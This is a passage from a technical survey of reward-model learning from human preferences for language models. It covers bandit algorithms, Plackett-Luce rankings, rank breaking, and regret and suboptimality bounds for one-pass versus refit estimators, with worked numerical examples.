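Suppose a person chooses among three responses: a polite one with features $(1,0)$, a detailed one with features $(0,1)$, and a plain one with features $(0,0)$. The weights start at zero, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\eta=1$, so each response has a predicted chance of a third. If the person picks the polite response, the weights become $(0.525,-0.225)$. The weight on detail falls because the person passed over the detailed response. Picking the polite response over the plain one in a pairwise comparison would have given $(0.4,0)$.

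### OFU-MNL+ and the value of a larger set

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit* (Lee and Oh, 2024) used this update in the algorithm OFU-MNL+. In each round, a website shows a user up to $K$ items. The user clicks one or none, and the site earns the clicked item's reward. Choosing nothing counts as an outside option with a score of 0, which adds 1 to the model's denominator.

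If all items have the same reward, the regret of OFU-MNL+ is of order $d\sqrt{T/K}$, and Lee and Oh proved a lower bound of the same order. The best earlier upper and lower bounds were of order $d\sqrt T$ and $d\sqrt T/K$, which differ by a factor of ten for sets of ten items. If the rewards differ, the upper and lower bounds are both of order $d\sqrt T$, regardless of set size.

When every item earns the same reward, the site loses only if the user clicks nothing, which becomes rare as the set grows. If every item has a score of 0, the chance of a click is 50% with one item and 90% with nine. Raising all the scores by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points with one item but only 0.9 with nine, so errors in the scores matter less in larger sets. With $K$ items, the variance of the reward is about $1/K$, and the regret grows with the square root of that variance.

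This benefit arises because mistakes do less harm, and it does not imply better estimates of the weights. It also depends on the outside option. Boudart and colleagues note that an outside option suits online shops but not language-model preferences, where the annotator must choose one of the responses. A developer fitting a reward model therefore can't count on the $1/\sqrt K$ factor.

### OFU-MNL++ and a smaller confidence set

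The confidence set behind OFU-MNL+ has a radius of order $B\sqrt d\,\log t\,\log K$, where $B$ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector (called $S$ for the logistic bandits above). In 2025, Lee and Oh reduced it to

$$\sqrt{d\log t}+B\sqrt d$$

with a new algorithm, OFU-MNL++. For 10 features, $B=5$, sets of ten and a million rounds, the two expressions come to about 500 and 28, before constants.

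A sharper form of self-concordance removes the factor $\log K$. Earlier proofs bounded how fast the curvature could change using the combined change in all the scores in a set. Lee and Oh showed that the largest change in any single score is enough, so the step size no longer has to grow with $K$.

A warm-up keeps $B$ from multiplying the growing term. Before each round, OFU-MNL++ checks whether any item's score is too uncertain. If so, it shows only the most uncertain item and updates a separate warm-up estimate. Otherwise it updates the main estimate, keeping it within a region around the warm-up estimate where every score is within a constant of its true value. ECOLog uses a similar check but refits to the rounds it has set aside, whereas OFU-MNL++ updates both estimates in one pass.

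The first version of the proof, from February 2025, had $B$ where the published version has $B\sqrt d$. It also compared integrals of two truncated Gaussians, which seems to be the step that Zhang and colleagues questioned. The published version cites Ville's inequality, a result about fair games that also supports GLB-OMD's confidence set.

Lee and Oh tested the algorithm for 3,000 rounds with two features, sets of up to five items and $B$ between 2 and 5. OFU-MNL++ had high regret during the warm-up and then the slowest growth in regret of all the methods. Their refit method, OFU-M²NL, was less sensitive to $B$ and did better early on, so the warm-up is worthwhile only if the system runs for long enough.

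### Rankings and rank breaking

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{x_k^\top\theta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{x_j^\top\theta}} .$$

If the values of $e^{x^\top\theta}$ for three responses are 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking them in that order is $\tfrac36\times\tfrac23$, or one third. Each factor is a multinomial logit probability, so a one-pass method can process a ranking of $K$ responses as $K-1$ successive choices and then discard it.

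Rank breaking splits a ranking into all its pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The method gives the correct probability for each pair when rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) explains that adding independent Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting the results produces a Plackett-Luce ranking. The order of any two responses therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model, whatever else is in the set. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that both the Plackett-Luce fit and the rank-broken fit converge to the true weights.

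Rank breaking converts a ranking into pairs and loses the connection between them. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows, but rank breaking counts it as a separate judgment. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) argues for fitting a choice model directly to rankings and single-best choices to avoid losing information in the conversion to pairs.

The table shows how many separate comparisons between two responses would be as informative as one answer about the whole set. The calculation assumes that the responses are equally good and that each pair is drawn at random from the set.

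| Responses | Pairs in the ranking | Favourite only | Ranking, Plackett-Luce fit | Ranking, rank-broken fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.3 |

Rank breaking wastes about 8% of the information in a ranking of five and 13% in a ranking of ten, a modest loss. The larger problem is that its curvature matrix $H$ is computed as if all the pairs were independent. When the $K$ responses are equally good, $H$ overstates the precision of the estimate by a factor of $(K+1)/3$, which is 2 for rankings of five and 3.7 for rankings of ten. A developer who uses $H$ to judge uncertainty has to correct for this, for example with a larger confidence radius.

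Learning only a person's favourite from a set is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons, however large the set. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found a similar limit when looking for the best of $n$ options. If people name only the winner, the number of rounds required is of the same order for sets of any size as for pairs. If people rank their top $m$, the lower bound on that number is $m$ times smaller. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) similarly reports that regret improves with the length of the ranking but not with the size of the set.

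### How many responses to rank

For several years, the published guarantees weakened as $K$, the number of responses ranked, increased. Zhu and colleagues' bound grows like $K^2$, so it is 25 times worse for rankings of ten than for pairs. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on squared error that grows like $K^4$, yet in its experiments longer rankings reduced the number of samples needed, by an order of magnitude on Nectar, a dataset of ranked language-model answers. The growth with $K$ came from the proofs. Under the Plackett-Luce model, longer rankings can't make estimation harder, because one could always ignore all but two of the responses.

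Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, gave the first guarantee for this setting that improves with $K$. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, starts each round with the most informative pair of responses and adds others as long as the average uncertainty within the set does not fall. It then updates the weights in one pass, using either the Plackett-Luce loss or rank breaking. They measure how much lower, on average, the true score of the response it finally recommends is than the best available. If every set has $K$ responses, this gap is of order

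$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

while their lower bound is $d/(K\sqrt T)$. Going from pairs to rankings of ten therefore reduces the number of rounds needed for a given guarantee by a factor of 5, and the lower bound leaves room for a factor of up to 25. The table's figure of 14 lies in between.

These rates apply only after a very large number of rounds. The full bound for rank breaking has a second term of order $e^{6B}d^2/T$, and the corresponding term for the Plackett-Luce loss is $K^4$ times larger. With 2,048 features and $B=1$, even the rank-breaking term stays above 1 for about the first 1.7 billion rounds.

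The experiments are more encouraging, with M-AUPO's gap shrinking as $K$ rose from 2 to 10 in simulations with five features and 200 rounds. At $K=5$, the gap ended at about 0.04 with the Plackett-Luce loss and 0.02 with rank breaking. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to how M-AUPO chooses sets, since the Plackett-Luce version has to approximate an average over possible rankings and the rank-breaking version does not. The result is therefore compatible with the small statistical loss in the table. For a developer who already has the rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss has the computational advantage, because it needs $K-1$ updates per ranking, while rank breaking needs $K(K-1)/2$.

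Lee and colleagues also used 5,000 prompts each from Nectar and the search dataset TREC-DL, with 2,048 features taken from a small language model. Over 20,000 rounds, rankings of up to seven answers again gave better results than shorter ones. But the experimenters generated the rankings from an existing reward model's scores, which they treated as the true scores, so the tests could not show whether people rank seven answers as reliably as two.

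*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings burden annotators more. Sorting ten responses by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and the resulting ranking provides about as much information as 14 separate comparisons. Ranking mostly saves reading, since the annotator reads ten responses, while 14 separate pairs could contain 28.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on rankings from a judge that can make mistakes. The judge, an image-interpreting model called GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five scenes from a simulated robot's attempts at a task. The best Plackett-Luce setting reached a mean success rate of 86%. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the pairwise methods, but the benefit did not reliably increase with length. Longer rankings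 put more similar-looking scenes side by side, which may make the judge less reliable and offset some of the extra information.

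## One-pass reward modelling for language models: the theory, 2023 to 2025

Developers use reward models to choose responses, so the theory for language models bounds both the error in the weights and the reward lost through those choices. The first analyses all assumed a full refit. In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced the refit with the second-order update from logistic bandits. They proved guarantees for three settings: the algorithm is given the comparisons, it chooses which comparisons to request, or users compare answers from a deployed system.

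### Suboptimality and regret

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks a response for each prompt. Its suboptimality is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x,\pi^*(x))-r(x,\pi(x))\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi^*$ always picks the response with the highest true reward. If a policy picks a response that scores 1 below the best on a tenth of prompts, and the best response on all others, its suboptimality is 0.1. This measure judges the final policy and ignores the quality of the responses shown while collecting data. Regret adds up the losses along the way, and in the deployment setting it counts both responses shown in each round.

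Both measures are in units of score, rather than the lost probability used in logistic bandits. The policies pick the best response from a given set, so they are simpler than a trained language model. The theory does not cover the reinforcement learning that would teach a language model to produce such responses.

### Fixed data and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues analysed a full refit to $n$ comparisons that someone else had collected. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error satisfies

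$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $B$ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. The bound contains a full factor of $\kappa$, as in the 2010 analysis of GLM-UCB, because $\Sigma$ ignores the local slopes.

A small error in this sense does not guarantee a good policy. A response that appears in few comparisons can get a high score by chance, and a greedy policy, which picks the highest estimated score, will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for any $n$ above 1. They proposed a pessimistic policy, which maximizes

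$$\hat J(\pi)=(\Phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-R\,\|\Phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},\qquad \Phi_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))].$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the confidence set and $v$ is a reference vector. The second term lowers the value of policies whose responses the data cover poorly. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$. In general, its suboptimality is at most of order

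$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}\;\|\Phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

The last factor measures only how well the data cover the best policy's responses, so the guarantee is no weaker if the data barely cover poor responses. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ if $\kappa$ is treated as a constant.

The reference vector $v$ handles features whose weights cannot be estimated from comparisons. Suppose two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so no amount of data gives information about the first weight. With $v=0$, the penalty can then become arbitrarily large as $\lambda$ shrinks. Setting $v=(1,0)$ removes the shared feature and changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies by true reward stays the same.

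Developers rarely compute such a penalty for a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model as a rough substitute. It keeps the language model close to the kinds of response that the data cover.

### Refits for chosen queries and live use

A developer who can choose the questions can also improve the coverage. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, gave an algorithm called APO for this purpose. In each round it refits the weights, recomputes the curvature matrix $H$ with every slope at the new estimate, and asks about the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

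$$\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\|_{H^{-1}} .$$

After $T$ rounds, APO averages all its past estimates and uses the greedy policy for that average. Das and colleagues proved that this policy's loss is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ on every prompt, up to logarithmic factors and powers of $B$.

They also constructed a case where drawing prompts at random fails. Each of $N$ prompts has two responses, whose feature difference is $(1,0)$ for every prompt except one, where it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. A random sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. If the first response also wins every comparison, a refit limited to weights of length $\alpha$ gives $(\alpha,0)$, which ranks the unusual prompt's responses in the wrong order. With $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$ and $T$ comparisons,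 this happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$. For 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, the probability is at least 98% and the loss on that prompt is 9.2.

This result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the same mistake lowers the reward by less than 0.001. The example is a good reason to look for rare prompts, but it doesn't show that random sampling usually produces a poor policy.

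Das and colleagues also tested a batch version of APO with GPT-2 and film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to label the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% selected at random.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gave the main earlier guarantee for live use. In its setting, a learner runs two policies and a person compares the resulting trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A complete response from a language model can be treated as a trajectory. The algorithm refits the weights every round, keeps all policies that might still be the best, and runs the two whose relative value is most uncertain. If the learner knows how actions change the state, the regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. Searching over all possible policies would be impractical for a language model, even without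 the refits.

### The one-pass algorithm and its confidence set

Li and colleagues use the OFUL-MLogB update with the feature difference as its input, starting from $\theta_1=0$ and $H_1=\lambda I$. For each new comparison, the algorithm computes the loss and gradient, forms $\tilde H_t$ from $H_t$ and the curvature at the current weights, and takes the second-order step. It projects the result if it is longer than $B$, updates $H_t$ with the slope at the new weights, and then discards the comparison.

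The confidence lemma assumes that feature vectors have length at most $L$. It sets $\eta=\tfrac12\ln2+BL+1$ and $\lambda=84\sqrt2\,\eta\,(dL^2+BL^3)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights then satisfy, at every round,

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{H_t}\le\beta_t,\qquad \beta_t=O\big(\sqrt d\,(\log(t/\delta))^2\big).$$

The radius has no factor of $\kappa$, although the constant inside the $O$ still grows with $B$ and $L$. All three guarantees below follow from this lemma.

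The lemma shows how the error scales, but its constants are far too large to give usable error bars with a language model's features. With $d=4{,}096$ and $B=L=1$, the prescribed $\lambda$ is about 1.1 million, while a single comparison adds at most 1 to $H$ in any direction. Using the constants in the proof with $\delta=0.05$, shrinking the confidence set to within 1 of the estimate in one direction would take nearly 400 million comparisons in that direction. The assumption $B=1$ already limits the weights that tightly.

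### Passive data: a pessimistic policy

In the passive setting, the algorithm has no control over the prompts or responses. It updates the weights as comparisons arrive and at the end chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\tilde J(\pi)=\Phi_\pi^\top\theta_{T+1}-\beta_{T+1}\|\Phi_\pi\|_{H_{T+1}^{-1}} .$$

This is the pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues with the one-pass estimate, the curvature matrix $H$ and no reference vector.

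Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a polite one with features $(1,0)$, a detailed one with features $(0,1)$ and a plain one with features $(0,0)$. The estimated weights are $(0.5,0.8)$. The curvature is 26 for politeness and 1 for detail, with no off-diagonal entries, and $\beta=1$. The polite response scores $0.5-1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.30, the detailed response scores $0.8-1=-0.2$, and the plain one scores 0. The pessimistic policy picks the polite response even though the detailed one has the higher estimate, because the data contain so little information about detail.

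Li and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi_{T+1})\le 2\beta_{T+1}\|\Phi_{\pi^*}\|_{H_{T+1}^{-1}} ,$$

which is of order $\sqrt d\,\|\Phi_{\pi^*}\|_{H_{T+1}^{-1}}$. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of a policy never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own pessimistic value, which is at least that of the best policy. The best policy's pessimistic value can fall short of its true value by at most $2\beta\|\Phi_{\pi^*}\|_{H^{-1}}$: once because the estimate may be too low, and once because of the penalty.

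Leaving out the reference vector weakens this theorem. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in every comparison, so $H$ stays at $\lambda$ in those directions. If $\Phi_{\pi^*}$ contains such features, the bound never falls to zero, no matter how much data is collected. Subtracting a suitable $v$, as Zhu and colleagues do, would fix this without changing the rest of the proof.

The constant computation time also applies only to the update, not to finding the best policy. The penalty depends on the average features over all prompts, so finding that policy requires searching jointly over the responses to every prompt.

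### Active data: the most uncertain pair

In the active setting, Li and colleagues use APO's query rule, but with the one-pass matrix:

$$(x_{t+1},a_{t+1},a'_{t+1})=\arg\max_{x,a,a'}\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\|_{H_{t+1}^{-1}} .$$

In the example, the uncertainty is about 0.20 for the polite and plain pair, 1 for the detailed and plain pair, and 1.02 for the polite and detailed pair, so the algorithm queries the last pair. As in APO, the final policy chooses the response with the highest reward under the average of all estimates, and its suboptimality is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$.

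This policy doesn't need a penalty, because the queries have reduced the uncertainty everywhere. At each round, the error in the estimated gap between any two responses to the same prompt is at most $\beta_t$ times that pair's uncertainty. The algorithm asks about the most uncertain pair, so no other pair has a larger error bound. Since each answer adds curvature, the uncertainties of the queried pairs add up to at most about $\sqrt{\kappa dT}$ over $T$ rounds, again omitting logarithms. Multiplying by $\beta_T$, which is of order $\sqrt d$, and dividing by $T$ gives the theorem's bound. Although Li and colleagues state the theorem for the average prompt, their proof covers every prompt, as the theorem for APO does.

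The factor $\sqrt\kappa$ enters because the rule selects pairs with large, poorly explored feature differences without accounting for how predictable the answer is. The selected pair might be an excellent response and a terrible one. The answer is then nearly certain and adds little curvature, so the algorithm may have to query similar pairs many times. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every query is this uninformative. For 4,096 features and $\kappa=150$, the expression $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ falls below 1 only after about 2.5 billion comparisons.

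### Deployment: two good answers

In deployment, users supply the prompts, and the system has to show two responses that are both good and worth comparing. An earlier measure by Ji, He and Gu counted the loss of only one response in each pair. Li and colleagues point out that a system could do well on that measure by showing one good response next to a random one. Their own measure counts the loss of both responses, so random exploration increases the measured loss.

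The first response has the highest estimated score. The second also gets a bonus for uncertainty relative to the first:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\phi(x_t,a)^\top\theta_t,\qquad a'_t=\arg\max_{a'}\Big\{\phi(x_t,a')^\top\theta_t+\beta_t\|\phi(x_t,a')-\phi(x_t,a_t)\|_{H_t^{-1}}\Big\}.$$

In the example, the system first picks the detailed response, which has an estimate of 0.8. For the second pick, the polite response scores $0.5+1.02=1.52$, the plain one scores 1.0, and the detailed one stays at 0.8 because it has no uncertainty relative to itself. The system therefore shows the detailed and polite responses. If both curvatures later reach 400 and the weights stay the same, the polite response scores about 0.57. The system then picks the detailed response twice, because no alternative is plausibly better.

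The regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$. To see why, let $a^*$ be the best response and $u_t=\|z_t\|_{H_t^{-1}}$ the uncertainty of the pair shown. Omitting the prompt from the notation, the confidence set gives

$$r(a^*)-r(a_t)\le(\phi(a^*)-\phi(a_t))^\top\theta_t+\beta_t\|\phi(a^*)-\phi(a_t)\|_{H_t^{-1}}\le(\phi(a'_t)-\phi(a_t))^\top\theta_t+\beta_tu_t\le\beta_tu_t .$$

The middle inequality holds because $a^*$ was a candidate for the second response but did not score higher than $a'_t$. The last holds because $a_t$ has the highest estimate. A similar argument shows that the second response loses at most $2\beta_tu_t$, so the average loss is at most $1.5\,\beta_tu_t$. A large loss can therefore occur only when the pair is still uncertain, and the sum of the $u_t$ has the same bound as in the active setting.

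In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) call this kind of rule "leader-follower" because the choice of the second option depends on the first. They trace it to Bengs and colleagues (2022), whose regret bound was of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

The table compares the guarantees. It omits logarithms and powers of $B$, and gives computation time only as a function of the number of comparisons. $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over all comparisons plus a regularization term.

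| Setting | Estimator | Suboptimality or regret | Time for comparison $t$ | Past comparisons stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Refit (Zhu and colleagues) | $\kappa\sqrt d\,\|\Phi_{\pi^*}\|_{V^{-1}}$ | $\log T$ on average | All |
| Passive | One-pass | $\sqrt d\,\|\Phi_{\pi^*}\|_{H^{-1}}$ | Constant | None |
| Active | Refit (Das and colleagues) | $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ | $t\log t$ | All |
| Active | One-pass | $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ | Constant | None |
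| Deployment | Refit (Pacchiano and colleagues) | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | $t\log t$ | All |
| Deployment | One-pass | $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | Constant | None |

### Does the update beat maximum likelihood?

Li and colleagues state that their confidence lemma improves on earlier bounds for maximum likelihood by a factor of at least $\sqrt\kappa$. They also claim better statistical and computational efficiency in the abstract of their NeurIPS version. They argue that earlier work bounded the refit's error, measured with $V$, by order $\kappa\sqrt d$. Since $V$ is at most $\kappa H$, the new lemma implies a bound of order $\sqrt{\kappa d}$ in the same measure. For $\kappa=172$, the average value they observed during training, the improvement would be a factor of about 13.

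But this compares two proofs, and the older one is loose. Faury and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a refit's error contains no factor of $\kappa$ when the local slopes enter the measure of distance. Das and colleagues proved the same for preference data, even though Li and colleagues cite their paper as a source of the $\kappa\sqrt d$ bound. Building on a confidence set by Lee, Yun and Jun, they showed that

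$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)}\le C\,B^{3/2}\sqrt{d\log(Bt/d)+\log(t/\delta)} ,$$

where features have length at most 1 and $H_t(\hat\theta_t)$ has all its slopes at the latest refit. With this bound in place of the one-pass lemma, the proofs for the passive and deployment settings work for a refit too. They give the same guarantees as the one-pass update, up to logarithms and powers of $B$. In the active setting, Li and colleagues themselves note that their bound is the same as that of Das and colleagues.

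Large-sample theory also makes it implausible that one-pass estimation has a real $\sqrt\kappa$ advantage over refitting. Zhu and colleagues show that, as comparisons accumulate, the refit's error approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information. Under standard conditions, no regular estimator can have a smaller covariance in the limit. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a one-pass estimate can therefore at best match a refit in the long run. For deployment, refitting now has the stronger guarantee, because Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved a regret bound in which $\kappa$ affects only a lower-order term.

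The saving in computation is more certain, but its size depends on the setting. In the active and deployment settings, the model must be up to date before the system can choose the next pair. APO, as analysed, refits the weights and then recomputes all $t$ slopes and the whole matrix. This recomputation alone takes order $td^2$ operations. The one-pass update takes order $d^2$ operations, plus those for any projection, so the saving grows with every round.

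In the passive setting, one refit at the end is enough. The solver makes about $\log T$ passes, each taking about $d$ operations per comparison. With 30,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, that is about 10 passes and roughly 41,000 operations per comparison, ignoring constants. The one-pass update takes about 17 million operations per comparison because it maintains a $d\times d$ matrix. A pessimistic policy requires such a matrix with either method, so the totals are then similar. For a developer who only wants the weights, the single refit takes much less computation, and the reason to choose the one-pass update would be that the comparisons can't be kept.

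### What fixed features leave out

All these guarantees for the one-pass update still assume a linear reward with known, fixed features. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers could also train the layers that produce the features.

If no weighting of the frozen features reproduces people's preferences, the true weight vector in the theorems does not exist. More comparisons would then improve the fit only as far as those features allow. For example, if the features don't distinguish a correct date from a wrong one, the model can't learn to score the correct date higher. Training the lower layers could add that distinction, but it would make $H_t$ out of date. Li and colleagues leave the analysis of changing features to future work.

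Existing guarantees for more general reward functions rely on stored data. Das and colleagues extended APO to general classes of preference functions by repeatedly fitting all past answers and discarding responses that are clearly worse. For the linear Bradley-Terry model, this version has a bound of order $\kappa d/\sqrt T$, a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ worse than APO's. Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid that extra factor for general reward functions. Their confidence set contains every function whose total loss on the past comparisons is close to the minimum, so checking a new candidate function requires the full history.

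## Near-unanimous preferences and preferences without a single score, 2025 to 2026

Li and colleagues' regret bound for deployment grows like $\sqrt\kappa$, whereas the best bounds for logistic bandits shrink when the best option almost always succeeds. The bounds differ because bandit regret measures lost probability, while preference regret measures lost reward. Two algorithms from 2025 and 2026 reduce the effect of $\kappa$ by showing people closely matched responses. Other work from the same period examines cases where no single score can explain people's choices.

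### Why kappa survives when regret counts reward

Suppose two responses score 10 and 0, so people prefer the first 99.995% of the time. After 22,028 comparisons of this pair, the standard error is about 1 for the estimated score gap and 0.000045 for the estimated choice probability. For two equally good responses, the same number of comparisons gives standard errors of 0.013 and 0.0034. The near-certain pair's standard error is therefore 74 times larger for the score gap and 74 times smaller for the probability.

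A logistic bandit benefits from the second effect, while a developer who wants the highest reward faces only the first. The developer can make up for this by choosing which responses to compare. If a response that scores 10 and one that scores 9 were each compared with the response that scores 0, the better one would lose about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 8,100. If they were compared with each other instead, the better one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to tell them apart.

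### SE-POPO: a sampler that improves in stages

Many online RLHF systems compare a response from the current language model with one from the initial model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that the current model soon wins nearly every comparison, and the results then provide little information for improving it further. Their algorithm, SE-POPO (NeurIPS 2025), works in stages. Within each stage, the second response comes from a fixed policy, the sampler. The algorithm looks for a policy that beats the sampler almost as often as the best policy would, and that policy becomes the next sampler. SE-POPO's exploration bonus favours reward functions that predict a high win rate against the sampler, rather than a high reward as in earlier methods.

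A stage only has to get win probabilities roughly right. If the sampler's response scores 10 below the best one, the best one beats it 99.995% of the time. Any response within 20 percentage points of that win rate beats the sampler's response at least 79.99% of the time, so it scores at least about 1.4 higher. About one stage per point of reward range therefore brings the sampler close to the best policy. After that, win rates are a good guide to reward. For any response that scores at most 1 above the sampler's, the lost reward is at most $20R$ times the lost win probability, where $R$ is the largest possible reward gap.

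To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's reward, SE-POPO needs on the order of

$$\frac{dR^7}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class of reward functions. All earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially in $R$. But $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21. At $R=10$ the two are 10 million and 22,000, so the improvement over a bound proportional to $e^R$ applies only to very large reward gaps.

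The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the class of reward functions contains the true one, and that the best policy is not too far from the starting model. It also assumes that the choice probability is linear in $d$ known features of the pair. A linear reward model generally violates this condition, because its probabilities are a logistic function of a linear score. An appendix extends the result with a more general measure of complexity. SE-POPO is not one-pass, because after each new comparison it refits the policy to all the comparisons of the current stage.

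In the experiments, a reward model judged the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training. SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, slightly higher than the 73.0% for the exploration method XPO and the 72.4% for iterative DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons without an exploration bonus.

A separate test is more informative about the idea because it kept iterative DPO and changed only the source of the second response. After three rounds, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current model, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. Chen and colleagues report that rewards changed much more between the second and third rounds when both responses came from the current model. Their table reverses the third-round average rewards for the two cases, apparently by mistake.

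### Saturation-insensitive dueling bandits

In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues present SI-CDB, an algorithm that needs no stages. They count the regret of both responses shown, as Li and colleagues do. If both responses are nearly as good as the best one, the choice between them is nearly even and therefore informative. Low regret for the first response alone would not ensure a nearly even choice, because the second could be much worse.

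In each round, SI-CDB fits a reward function $\hat r$ to all past comparisons and picks the response $a$ with the highest estimated reward. It then searches over every response $a'$ and every reward function $r$ in the confidence set for the pair that maximizes

$$2r(a')-\hat r(a')-2r(a).$$

With these coefficients, the errors of $\hat r$ and $r$ on the gap between the two responses shown are enough to bound the round's regret. When both errors are small, the true gap is also small, so the proof can use the steep part of the logistic curve. When either error is large, the proof uses the curve's smallest slope, but it also bounds the number of such rounds.

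For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{BT}+d^2B^2\kappa^2 .$$

The leading term no longer contains $\kappa$, but with 10 features and $B=5$ the second term is about 1.2 trillion, and the whole bound is uninformative for roughly the first 60 billion rounds. The guarantee also covers nonlinear rewards, provided the true reward function is in the class and the system solves both optimization problems exactly. SI-CDB has to store every comparison because the fit and the confidence set both depend on the loss over the full history.

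Zhang and colleagues show that replacing the confidence set with an ellipsoid turns the rule for linear rewards into the deployment rule of Li and colleagues, with an uncertainty bonus twice as large. The $\sqrt\kappa$ in their theorem is therefore probably an artifact of the proof.

The same division into rounds in fact works for their one-pass confidence set. Let $u_t$ be the uncertainty of the pair shown and $\beta_t$ the confidence radius. If $\beta_tu_t\le1$, both responses score within 2 of the best, and the updated estimate puts their gap at no more than about 3, where the slope is 0.045. These rounds contribute regret of order $d\sqrt T$. In every other round, $u_t$ exceeds $1/\beta_t$ and the slope is at least $1/\kappa$, which limits the number of such rounds to about $\kappa d^2$. The total is of order

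$$d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2,$$

up to logarithms and powers of $B$, and the system doesn't have to store any comparisons.

### Two logistic-bandit results from 2026

Simple regret is the bandit counterpart of suboptimality, because it counts only the loss of the final recommendation. In January 2026, Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, proved that the best possible worst-case rate for logistic bandits is

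$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\kappa_*T}},$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa_*$ is one over the slope at the best option. Their algorithm MULOG achieves this rate by trying the most uncertain option in each round, and it refits to the full history every time.

With 10 features, a best option that scores 10, and 10 million rounds, the rate is 0.00002 in units of probability. Multiplying by $\kappa_*$ converts this to a score of 0.47. The flat curve is therefore a serious obstacle to finding the response with the highest reward if each option stands for a response compared with the same weak opponent.

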